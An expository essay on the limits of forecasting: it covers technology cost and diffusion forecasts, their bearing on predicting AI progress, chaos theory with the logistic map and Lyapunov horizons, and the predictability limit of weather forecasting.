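Even a good date forecast can be hard to use when growth is hyperbolic. The quantity in the example takes nine years to grow from 1 to 10, less than eleven months to reach 100, and just under five weeks more to reach 1,000. A five-week error matters little to someone planning a decade ahead, but it is serious for someone who intends to act between 100 and 1,000, because the level may pass 1,000 before the date forecast for 100. The speed claim is therefore partly right, since fast growth can leave little time between a warning and the event even when forecasters know roughly when both will come.

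No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in finite systems to slow growth well before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but they don't know where this would happen for AI research. The year-10 date is therefore a rough guide to when growth would be fastest if the equation held for long enough. Whether it would hold is much less certain than the starting value.

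### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

The calculations so far assume smooth growth, but real trends have good and bad years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how much this variation affects forecasts. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. The 53 included transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, dozens of industrial chemicals, Japanese beer and American milk.

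Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available by then and checking the result against what happened. Each forecast used six consecutive years of costs. They took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over those years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

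Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. If a shortage makes solar modules 10 per cent more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10 per cent. The usual alternative is to fit a fixed trend line and assume that costs return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, particularly for the near future.

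Apart from a correction for small samples, the model gives this formula for the expected squared error of a forecast of log cost:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term *τ* comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the trend perfectly. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from misestimating the trend, which also causes the gap between 8 and 12 in the effective-compute example.

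With five past changes, the two sources of error are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the terms are 20 and 80, so the misestimated trend causes four fifths of the squared error. With 16 past changes, the terms at twenty years are 20 and 25. In Farmer and Lafond's main comparison, which used up to 16 past changes, longer records reduced the errors roughly as the formula predicts. If the underlying trends had been shifting a lot, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Some trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting pointless.

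The squared errors were about twice what this simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year, and chose the amount to fit the observed errors. With this adjustment, the model matched the growth of errors over nearly the whole range from one to 20 years. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long lead times, but up to 11 years ahead the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

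They also used the method to forecast the future cost of solar modules. From 33 yearly changes up to 2013, they predicted that the cost would probably keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, and put the chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveys the decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

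The experience curve, a common model of why costs fall, assumes that cost falls by a constant factor each time total past production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They found that it forecast costs about as well as a plain time trend, even though they gave it the true future production figures. Production of most of these goods had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so each doubling took about the same number of years and the two methods gave similar forecasts.

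The two methods would give different forecasts if production stopped growing at its usual pace. This matters for AI because much of the growth in effective compute comes from rising investment. Anyone who extrapolates a time trend from the past decade is assuming that investors will keep increasing their spending at the same rate. With a model that linked progress to spending, forecasters could at least estimate what would happen if that rate changed, provided that spending causes the progress.

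### Whether faster technologies are harder to forecast

Farmer and Lafond's data also allow a direct test of the speed argument, because the technologies improved at very different rates. The technologies that improved faster were noisier, and a straight line relating the yearly shock *K* to the rate of improvement explains 87 per cent of the variation between technologies (R² = 0.87).

However, the noise rose less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted the logarithms of both quantities and found that *K* ≈ 0.51 × (rate of improvement)^0.72, with an R² of 0.73. By this fit, a technology that improves ten times as fast has yearly shocks about five times as large.

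Dividing the shock by the rate of improvement expresses the noise in years of progress. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, one year's noise equals about 1.2 years of progress. At 50 per cent a year it equals about 0.6 years. (These are continuous rates, and at 50 per cent the cost falls by 39 per cent over a year.) The straight-line fit gives 1.2 and 0.8 years, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which fit one prefers. Individual technologies vary a good deal around either:

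| Technology | Rate of improvement a year | Typical yearly shock | Shock in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyvinyl chloride | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

The speed argument assumes that forecast error depends on how much change lies ahead, regardless of how many years it takes. If a random walk ran ten times faster, its yearly shocks would be about 3.2 times larger (the square root of ten), because many small shocks partly cancel. The fitted increase is about fivefold. Fast technologies therefore have somewhat larger errors even over the same amount of progress, so for level forecasts the assumption, if anything, understates their errors.

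Faster progress makes it easier to forecast when a technology will reach a given level. If only the accumulated shocks are counted, a technology that improves ten times as fast has one-sixth the date error, in years. Even when the levels are the same number of years away, the faster technology's date error is about half as large. The speed argument is therefore right that faster progress makes levels at a given lead time harder to forecast, but it would be wrong to conclude that milestones become harder to date.

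Coal is an example of the slow extreme. According to Farmer and Lafond, its inflation-adjusted price has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no clear trend. Assuming no change would have given a reasonable forecast of the price decades ahead, but there was no trend from which to forecast when it would halve.

The close link between speed of improvement and noise relies heavily on five of the 53 technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), the only ones that improved faster than about 12 per cent a year. The comparison is also between different technologies, so it may not show what happens when a single technology accelerates. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect the link, but they suggested that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

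They also chose the 53 technologies with hindsight, using each one's whole record. Nuclear electricity in the United States failed the test because it became more expensive, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Experts kept underestimating its cost by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Forecasters can evidently make large errors even when progress is slow or negative.

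Growth curves can sometimes forecast outcomes too. Farmer and Lafond calculated the chance that solar modules would become cheaper than an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013. Solar prices were falling 10 per cent a year, while the rival's price stayed flat on average. Because these trends differ, the model can forecast a crossover, expected after about 11 years, and give the probability that it will have happened by any other date.

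When two rivals improve at the same average rate, the leader is expected to stay ahead, and only shocks can change that. Suppose one product costs half as much as the other and their shocks are independent. With the fitted noise and no carry-over between years, the product that starts out more expensive has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being cheaper after five years if both improve at 5 per cent a year, and almost a 1 in 4 chance if both improve at 50 per cent. A twofold lead equals 14 years of progress at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one. Fast progress may therefore make it easier to forecast when AI developers will pass a milestone but harder to forecast which of them will be first.

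### Forecasts of how technologies spread

Costs are one way to follow a technology, and another is to count how many people use it or how much of it exists. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, a working paper from August 2026, studied the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. In their preferred version the growth rate is

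*k*(1 − (*Y*/*L*)^(2/3))

where *Y* is current adoption, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the very beginning. Each technology has its own *k* and *L*, but after adjusting for these the 120 curves have remarkably similar shapes.

The working paper describes its point forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when they are made decades ahead and a technology has reached only 5 per cent of its ceiling. The results are a little less favourable in the tables of Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), which contains an earlier version of the study. There, the typical error was a factor of about 2.5 for forecasts from 5 per cent and 1.4 for forecasts from the halfway point. A factor of 2.5 is still impressive for technologies that took decades to spread, since it represents roughly four years of growth at the early rate typical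 of the sample.

The evidence that faster growth brings more noise is much weaker for adoption than for costs. Wagenvoort found only a slight positive relation between growth and noise in adoption, with an R² of 0.06, and thought it might be spurious. If there is no relation, doubling the growth rate halves the noise measured in years of progress. Dates would then be even easier to forecast for fast technologies than the cost data suggest.

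Dates are much harder to forecast near the ceiling, where growth is slow. By the formula above, a technology at 90 per cent of its ceiling grows at only 7 per cent of its initial rate, so a small error in the predicted level becomes a large error in the predicted date. Wagenvoort tested this by fitting curves to early data and predicting when each technology would reach later levels. With data up to 10 per cent of the ceiling, the median forecast was 1.6 years too late for the halfway mark and 6 years too late for the 90 per cent mark. With data only up to 2.5 per cent, it was about 8 and 12 years too late. These tests used each technology's true ceiling, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess.

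Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the data show little about where it will level off. The working paper's 90 per cent interval for solar energy in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. World electricity generation from all sources was 31 petawatt-hours in 2024. The thesis version gave a wider interval, 13 to 470, but a similar median of about 80, compared with about 85 in the working paper.

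The ceiling affects forecasts of near dates far less than forecasts of distant ones. The world had 2.2 terawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Wagenvoort calculated that capacity would reach 5.5 terawatts, the International Energy Agency's 2030 milestone on a path to net-zero emissions, in 2030 if the ceiling is 26 terawatts and in 2029 if it is 40. It would reach the agency's 2050 milestone of 24.2 terawatts in 2049 with the lower ceiling and in 2039 with the higher one. Milestones are easy to date only while growth stays exponential, and it may be impossible to tell from the early data when that will end.

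The model's prediction intervals were also too narrow at first. When Wagenvoort used data up to 10 per cent of the ceiling to predict the year a technology would reach half its ceiling, the 68 per cent intervals contained the true year only 33 per cent of the time. Widening them in line with past errors raised this to 55 per cent. The sample contains only technologies that reached at least 80 per cent of their estimated ceiling, which probably makes adoption look more predictable than it is. Nuclear power did reach that level, but its growth fell from about 15 to about 5 per cent a year after the Chernobyl accident, and no smooth curve fitted to earlier data would have predicted the drop.

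### From costs and adoption to AI capability

The AI trend most like these cost curves is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues cite one study that estimated this price has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that put the fall at about thirteenfold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, fell only 2.3-fold a year. If Farmer and Lafond's fits held at a tenfold yearly fall, which is far beyond the data behind them, one year's noise would equal five to nine months of progress.

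The AI record is also short, with only about three yearly changes from which to estimate the trend. In any forecast more than three years ahead, error in the estimated trend therefore contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do. Part of the fall in prices comes from competition between suppliers, which can't push prices below cost for long. Prices may therefore start to fall more slowly even if the technology keeps improving at the same pace.

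A cost curve also starts only once a product exists. It can help a forecaster estimate when a task that AI can already do for $1,000 will cost $1, but not when AI will first do a task that no system can yet do at any price. Adoption curves start later still. They may be useful for estimating how long a new AI system would take to spread through the economy, and so the delay between building AGI and transforming society, but they can't show when AGI will be built.

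Capability has no natural unit, either. Electricity is easier to forecast because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any decade. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that television sets are harder, because their quality improved so much that the price of "a television" refers to different things in different years. AI is more like televisions. Time horizons express progress in hours of human work, but METR warns in its note that the measure is imprecise and isn't how long an AI system can work on its own.

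Capability has no natural unit, so the size of an error in its forecast level depends partly on the chosen scale. Genewein and colleagues consider two ways effective compute could turn into capability. If capability is proportional to compute, it grows exponentially, and a range of 8 to 12 times a year for compute growth leaves a 7.6-fold uncertainty after five years. If each equal step in capability needs ten times more compute, capability grows in a straight line, and the same range leaves an uncertainty of only about 20 per cent. They think the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between.

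The date on which compute passes a given mark is the same on both scales. This is an advantage of date forecasts, but only if we know which mark matters. For solar power, a government can choose a target in terawatts and wait for capacity to reach it. For transformative AI, nobody knows what level of compute, benchmark score or time horizon would be enough, and we can't work that out from a cost or adoption curve, however regular it is.

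## What chaos is and how it limits prediction

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but two nearly identical starting states eventually lead to unrelated later states. The sensitivity claim applies this idea to AI.

A chaotic system, as usually described, has four properties. It is deterministic, so its present state fixes everything that follows, and two copies in exactly the same state would stay identical. It is bounded, so its quantities stay within a limited range, as air temperatures do. It is sensitive to initial conditions, so states that start very close together move apart, on average exponentially. Finally, it is mixing, which means that any small cluster of starting states eventually spreads over the system's whole range. In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009), the philosopher Charlotte Werndl compares mixing to a drop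 of ink spreading through a glass of water.

Paths that keep separating inside a limited space must eventually turn back. ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos*, part of an online physics textbook, compares the motion to kneading dough. Stretching the dough pulls neighbouring specks of flour apart, and folding it puts specks from distant parts side by side.

Mathematicians have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024) lists counterexamples to all the definitions it discusses, and Werndl notes that some systems usually classed as chaotic are unbounded. But the four properties fit the best-known examples, including simple models of the weather.

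### The logistic map and the Lyapunov horizon

The logistic map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Biologists have used maps of this kind as rough models of animal populations, with *x* as the population divided by its maximum. If *x* starts at 0.3, the next two values are 0.84 and 0.5376. The table compares this path with one that starts a millionth higher.

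| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.5826 | 0.5114 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 0.9727 | 0.9995 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 0.1061 | 0.0021 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 | 0.909 |

Each step multiplies a small gap by the steepness of the map at that point, |4 − 8*x*|. The gap nearly quadruples when *x* is close to 0 or 1, and it shrinks when *x* lies between 0.375 and 0.625, as happened after step 16. The Lyapunov exponent *λ* is the long-run average of the logarithm of these factors. For this map it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, so a small gap doubles each step on average.

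An initial error *δ* therefore grows to roughly *δ*e^(*λt*) after a time *t*. Setting this equal to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate and solving for time gives the Lyapunov horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(tolerance / initial error)

With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, *T* is ln(100,000)/0.69, or about 17 steps. In the table, the gap first passed 0.1 at step 18. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would add only ten steps. To forecast 100 steps ahead, the forecaster would need to know the starting value to 31 decimal places. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani point out in *Prediction and Inference* (2024) that the horizon depends only weakly on the initial error. It depends much more on *λ*, because halving *λ* doubles the horizon.

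*Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) provides a good check of the formula. Schötz and Boers used the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simple model of a heated fluid. They measured time in Lyapunov times, or units of 1/*λ*, and counted a forecast as valid until its error passed half the system's standard deviation. When they rounded the starting state to 32-bit numbers and then solved the equations, the forecast lasted 15.7 Lyapunov times. With 64-bit numbers, which are about 500 million times more precise, it lasted 34.7. The gain of 19 Lyapunov times is close to the 20 that the formula predicts.

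Schötz and Boers also trained a model on past data alone, without the equations. From the same rounded starting values, it predicted about as well as the equations did, so the starting error limited the forecast, not the model. They conclude that people could in principle predict chaotic systems as far ahead as they liked, given enough measurements of high enough precision. This holds for equations on a computer, but in a physical system, heat and quantum effects keep the starting error above some minimum.

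Real measurements are also much cruder than 32-bit numbers. If a forecaster knows the starting state only to within a tenth of the standard deviation, she can forecast ln 5, or about 1.6, Lyapunov times ahead with the same tolerance. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting methods, advises great care with claims to have forecast a noisy chaotic system more than one Lyapunov time ahead.

Errors in the model limit prediction in much the same way as errors in measurement. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) derives a version of the formula for trained models, in which a term for the model's error appears alongside the starting error inside the logarithm. Better instruments therefore improve forecasts little once the model is the larger source of error.

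Errors in a chaotic system can grow very slowly. According to *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million. So astronomers can calculate the planets' positions over tens of millions of years, but not much beyond 100 million. By ChaosBook's rule of thumb, chaos matters when the Lyapunov horizon is much shorter than the period of interest.

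The formula is also less reliable for systems that combine fast and slow processes. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that the Lyapunov exponent of such a system mostly reflects its fastest process. Tiny errors grow at that rate, but larger ones may grow much more slowly. The exponent may then be unrelated to how long a forecast lasts, so a high exponent does not always mean a short horizon.

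### Pinball and the limits of intelligence

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used pinball to argue that chaos would limit how well even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster could predict. In his simplified game, a ball moves without friction between three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

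Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the balls hit its surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* = 5*d* apart.

So each bounce multiplies the error by about five, and twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit a disk dead centre, the other would miss it.

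By the same arithmetic, a player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Improving her aim a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine more. Heninger argues that neither she nor a superintelligence with perfect equipment could usefully go further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more exact.

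Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger says this is because skilled players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Critics think this undermines his broader conclusion that people who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Experts play consistently well without predicting how the ball would bounce among the disks.

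The critics add that controlling a system is a different problem from predicting it. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would never need to predict its path 12 bounces ahead. If each nudge put the ball back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next nudge. Sensitivity even helps, since a very small push is enough to change the ball's path.

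I think the critics are right about skill, but the calculation still limits anyone who has to forecast the ball's path without touching it.

 It does not stop a spectator who knows how good the player is from expecting a high score, just as with Kasparov's chess games.

### Why exponential growth is not chaos

Gaps also widen exponentially under ordinary exponential growth, but they stay the same in percentage terms. If two quantities start at 100 and 101 and both grow tenfold a year, the gap between them grows from 1 to 100,000 in five years but is still 1 per cent. In the logistic map, the two starting values differed by 0.0003 per cent, and by step 20 one value was 28 times the other.

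Growth also involves no folding. ChaosBook illustrates this with a pinball table that has only one or two disks. Paths separate there too, but they never meet again, so the motion is not chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a quantity that starts at 0.5 and grows by 10 per cent at each step. It never returns near 0.5, whereas a chaotic system keeps returning close to its earlier states.

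Growth also differs from chaos in that, when two quantities grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger. In the logistic map, by contrast, the path that started slightly higher was lower at step 5, higher at step 17 and lower again at step 18.

In many systems, chaos is impossible if paths keep their order. For example, if a single quantity changes smoothly at a rate that depends only on its current level, two of its paths can never cross, because at the crossing they would have the same level and therefore the same future. Such a quantity can only keep rising, keep falling or stay still. Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the S-curves of technology adoption all fit this description, so none of them can be chaotic. The logistic map also has only one variable, but it can be chaotic because it moves in jumps, which allow one path to leap over another.

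Something similar holds for many systems with more than one variable. *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)* describes a theorem by the mathematician Morris Hirsch about smoothly changing systems that preserve order in a strong sense. The typical bounded paths of these systems settle towards steady states, however many variables the systems have. Mathematicians cannot in general rule out chaos in systems that lack this property, though such systems need not be chaotic.

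Under growth, a small starting error therefore barely changes the predicted date of a milestone, but in a chaotic system, dates beyond the prediction horizon are as hard to predict as levels. For example, the logistic map exceeds 0.99 about once every 16 steps on average, but knowing its starting value to six decimal places is not enough to predict whether it will do so at step 100.

### Randomness, tipping points and complexity

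Chaotic motion can look random, but in a random system the present state only partly determines the future. Two copies of a random system in exactly the same state would soon differ, so even perfect measurement would not allow exact prediction. *Chaos or Noise* distinguishes the two kinds of system by the Lyapunov exponent, which is finite for a deterministic system and infinite for a random one. Instruments cannot resolve arbitrarily small differences, so data alone often cannot show whether a system is chaotic or random. The jittering of a small particle in water, for example, fits a random model, a chaotic one and even a regular one.

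Forecast errors also grow differently in the two models. In the random-walk model of technology costs, the typical error from future shocks grows with the square root of time, so forecasting four times as far ahead doubles it. In the logistic map, the error doubles every step, so it stays negligible for most of the forecast and then makes the forecast useless within a few steps.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves into a different lasting state. For example, when a ball is near the top of a ridge between two valleys, a tiny push may decide which valley it rolls into. Further down the slope, the same push doesn't change the outcome, and once the ball is in a valley, friction brings different paths together. Better measurement also helps more here than it does with chaos. If the ball may start anywhere in a strip one metre wide across the ridge, a forecaster who measures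 its position to within a centimetre will be unsure of the valley in about 2 per cent of cases. Measuring ten times more accurately cuts this to 0.2 per cent.

Complexity is distinct from chaos, since a system with one variable can be chaotic and one with thousands can settle down. Complexity makes forecasting harder partly because it makes a system's behaviour harder to learn. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani consider a forecaster who has no equations and searches past records for a state like the present one. The length of the record she needs grows as (range/precision)^*D*, where *D* is roughly the number of variables required to describe the system's long-run motion. To find a match to within 5 per cent of the range, she needs a record about 8,000 times as long as the system's typical timescale if *D* is 3, and more than a billion times as long if *D* is 7.

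According to Gammaitoni and Vulpiani, tides are chaotic but have a *D* of only 3 or 4, and nineteenth-century scientists predicted them well from past records. They estimate that the atmosphere's *D* is in the thousands. Lorenz tried to predict the weather from old charts in the 1960s, but this failed because no past state was similar enough.

### Whether chaos brings a new kind of unpredictability

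People knew that small errors could spoil forecasts long before they studied chaos, and philosophers disagree about what chaos adds. Werndl found a counterexample to each of the usual answers. One answer is that no starting measurement is precise enough to keep a forecast of a chaotic system accurate forever. Another is that errors grow exponentially. Both are also true of simple exponential growth, which is not chaotic. Errors in a chaotic system can also shrink, as they do in some regions of the Lorenz system.

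The philosopher Peter Smith suggested that chaos is novel because it combines a predictable overall pattern with unpredictable detail. The pattern he meant is an attractor, a limited set of states that the system approaches from many different starting points. Werndl replied that some chaotic systems have no attractor, and that some non-chaotic systems show the same combination.

Her own answer relies on mixing, which means that information about the sufficiently distant past makes practically no difference to the probability of any event. The logistic map, for instance, produces values below 0.5 half the time. Someone who knows that it started within a millionth of 0.3 can say with certainty whether its value will be below 0.5 at step 5. For step 30, they can say only that the chance is about 50 per cent, which they could have said without measuring anything. Under exponential growth, by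 contrast, old information stays useful, because if two quantities grow at the same rate, the one that was larger a century ago is larger now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt about defining chaos by mixing, partly because that definition would count some linear systems as chaotic. It also calls the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable "a myth", since weather forecasts are useful despite chaos. Werndl could accept this point, because her claim concerns only the sufficiently distant past. Her account also fits the idea of a forecast horizon well.

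Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, applies similar reasoning to the butterfly effect, the popular image of a butterfly whose wingbeat leads to a distant tornado. If the butterfly had kept still and everything else had been the same, the tornado would probably not have happened. But learning that the butterfly flapped its wings does not change the probability of a tornado. A system can therefore be sensitive to small changes even though no single small cause is worth a forecaster's attention.

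### Three signs of chaos

Strict definitions of chaos refer to infinitely small errors and infinitely long times, which nobody can observe. Looser tests can mislead, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, one can fit an exponential to any growth in uncertainty. It is safer to look for three signs together:

1. Nearly identical starts diverge at a steady average rate.
2. Better measurement extends the forecast only logarithmically.
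3. The error stops growing once it is as large as the spread of climatology, the system's long-run distribution, and statistical forecasts still work.

Exponential growth shows the first two signs if the forecaster measures errors in absolute terms, but its errors never level off. A random system lacks the second sign, because better measurement stops improving the forecast beyond some point. Errors also level off after a tipping point, but a forecaster who knows which valley the ball rolled into can still beat climatology long afterwards.

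In the logistic map, two unrelated values differ by about 0.4 on average. Once neighbouring paths have lost all connection, the gap between them fluctuates around that level. A forecaster who keeps running the equations past this point does worse than one who always predicts the long-run average of 0.5. The first has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.50, and the second has one of 0.35. Good probability forecasts are still possible, because the value is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 per cent of the time.

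Statistical forecasts of chaotic systems can be very precise. ChaosBook calculates, to 31 decimal places, the rate at which balls escape from between the disks of a pinball table, where the disks have radius 1, their centres are 6 apart and each ball moves at speed 1. The rate is about 0.41, so roughly a third of the remaining balls leave in each unit of time, but nobody could predict far in advance when a particular ball will leave.

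Such forecasts need a model that reproduces the system's long-run behaviour. A model can be accurate over short periods and still fail to do this. *Position* reports that many forecasting models, when run long enough on chaotic data, settle on a constant value or a repeating cycle, which the real system never does.

To check for all three signs, researchers need a long record of how the system behaves and many runs from nearly identical starting points, which a good model can supply. Meteorologists have both a record and a model, so weather is the best-tested case.

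## What weather forecasting has found about the limit

Weather forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn how accurate they were, so they can measure how skill falls as they predict further ahead. Their standard test uses the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that steer the weather near the ground. Forecasters subtract the average map for the time of year from both the predicted and observed maps, then correlate the two results. This anomaly correlation is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a worthless one. By convention, a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 0.6.

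The best global forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), passed this test up to 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days ahead by 2018, a gain of roughly a day per decade (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, 2019). Hurricane track forecasts improved at a similar pace. In the Atlantic, five-day track forecasts in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990.

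### The two-week estimate

In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues published an influential estimate of how far ahead anyone could ever forecast the weather. They used what researchers now call twin experiments, in which a modeller runs the same model twice from slightly different starting states and measures how fast the two runs separate. Nobody knows the atmosphere's true starting state exactly, so if the model is realistic, a real forecast should go wrong at least that fast.

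Charney's group concluded from three early global models that small errors double about every five days, as Lorenz (1982) recounts in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*. They put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". At their rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks (2.8 doublings). The estimate therefore depended on both the size of the errors in weather observations and how fast they grew.

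*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a review of this early work, shows that the two-week figure was rough. In one set of the group's runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere vanished after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the pattern of the initial error. The review describes the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models, not a limit set by fundamental physics.

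More realistic models gave shorter doubling times. A 1969 model that included moisture gave three days, and in 1982 Lorenz got about 2.4 days from ECMWF's model. He did this without running the model again. Each day ECMWF had already made forecasts for one to ten days ahead, so he could treat yesterday's forecast for a given date and the previous day's forecast for the same date as twins. He used 100 dates from the winter of 1980–81. The smallest differences, about 25 metres in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 metres. He fitted this pattern with the equation

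d*E*/d*t* = *aE* − *bE*²

where *E* is the error and *a* is the growth rate of very small errors, from which he calculated the 2.4 days. The second term stops the growth once the two forecasts have nothing in common. This is the levelling-off that distinguishes chaos from exponential growth.

Lorenz used the same data to put two bounds on predictability. The skill forecasters regularly achieve is a lower bound. The rate at which twins separate gives an upper bound, provided the real atmosphere is at least as unstable as the model. He found the two bounds reasonably close together and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Forecasts have since improved by about that much.

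### Why better measurement may stop helping

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that more precise measurements probably can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. They could if errors doubled every three days whatever their size, because halving the errors in the observations would then always add three days to the forecast, and forecasters could see as far ahead as they liked, as with the logistic map. Lorenz proposed that some fluids are deterministic but "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two random ones within a certain time, and making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

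His reason was that small motions become unpredictable faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a large storm take days to double, but errors in a thunderstorm or a whirl of dust take hours or minutes. These small-scale errors then disturb the larger motions around them. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that after a day or so they would produce errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large-scale temperature and wind. The large-scale errors would then double every three days, like errors present from the start. By his account, even perfect observations of every large weather system would have extended forecasts at the time by only about a day.

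The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple numerical illustration. Suppose a model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and can forecast large storms 7 days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets it represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However many times the modellers repeat this, the total never exceeds

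7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

How quickly the gains shrink depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If their energy falls off as *k*^(−*p*), where *k* is the number of waves that fit into a fixed distance (larger for smaller motions), the time an eddy takes to turn over varies as *k*^((*p*−3)/2). The doubling time at each scale should be roughly proportional to this turnover time. If *p* is 3, the doubling time is the same at every scale, each halving of scale gains as much as the last, and there is no final limit. If *p* is less than 3, the gains shrink and their sum is finite. For motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, *p* is about 5/3. Each gain is then 0.63 times the one before, and the series adds up to 2.7 times its first term, which would extend Palmer's 7 days to 19.

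This limit is stricter than the one in simple chaotic systems such as Lorenz's three equations of 1963. When Lorenz asked in a 1972 talk whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, he was describing his 1969 result. Palmer points out that popular accounts wrongly trace the butterfly effect to the 1963 equations, which contain no interaction between large and small motions.

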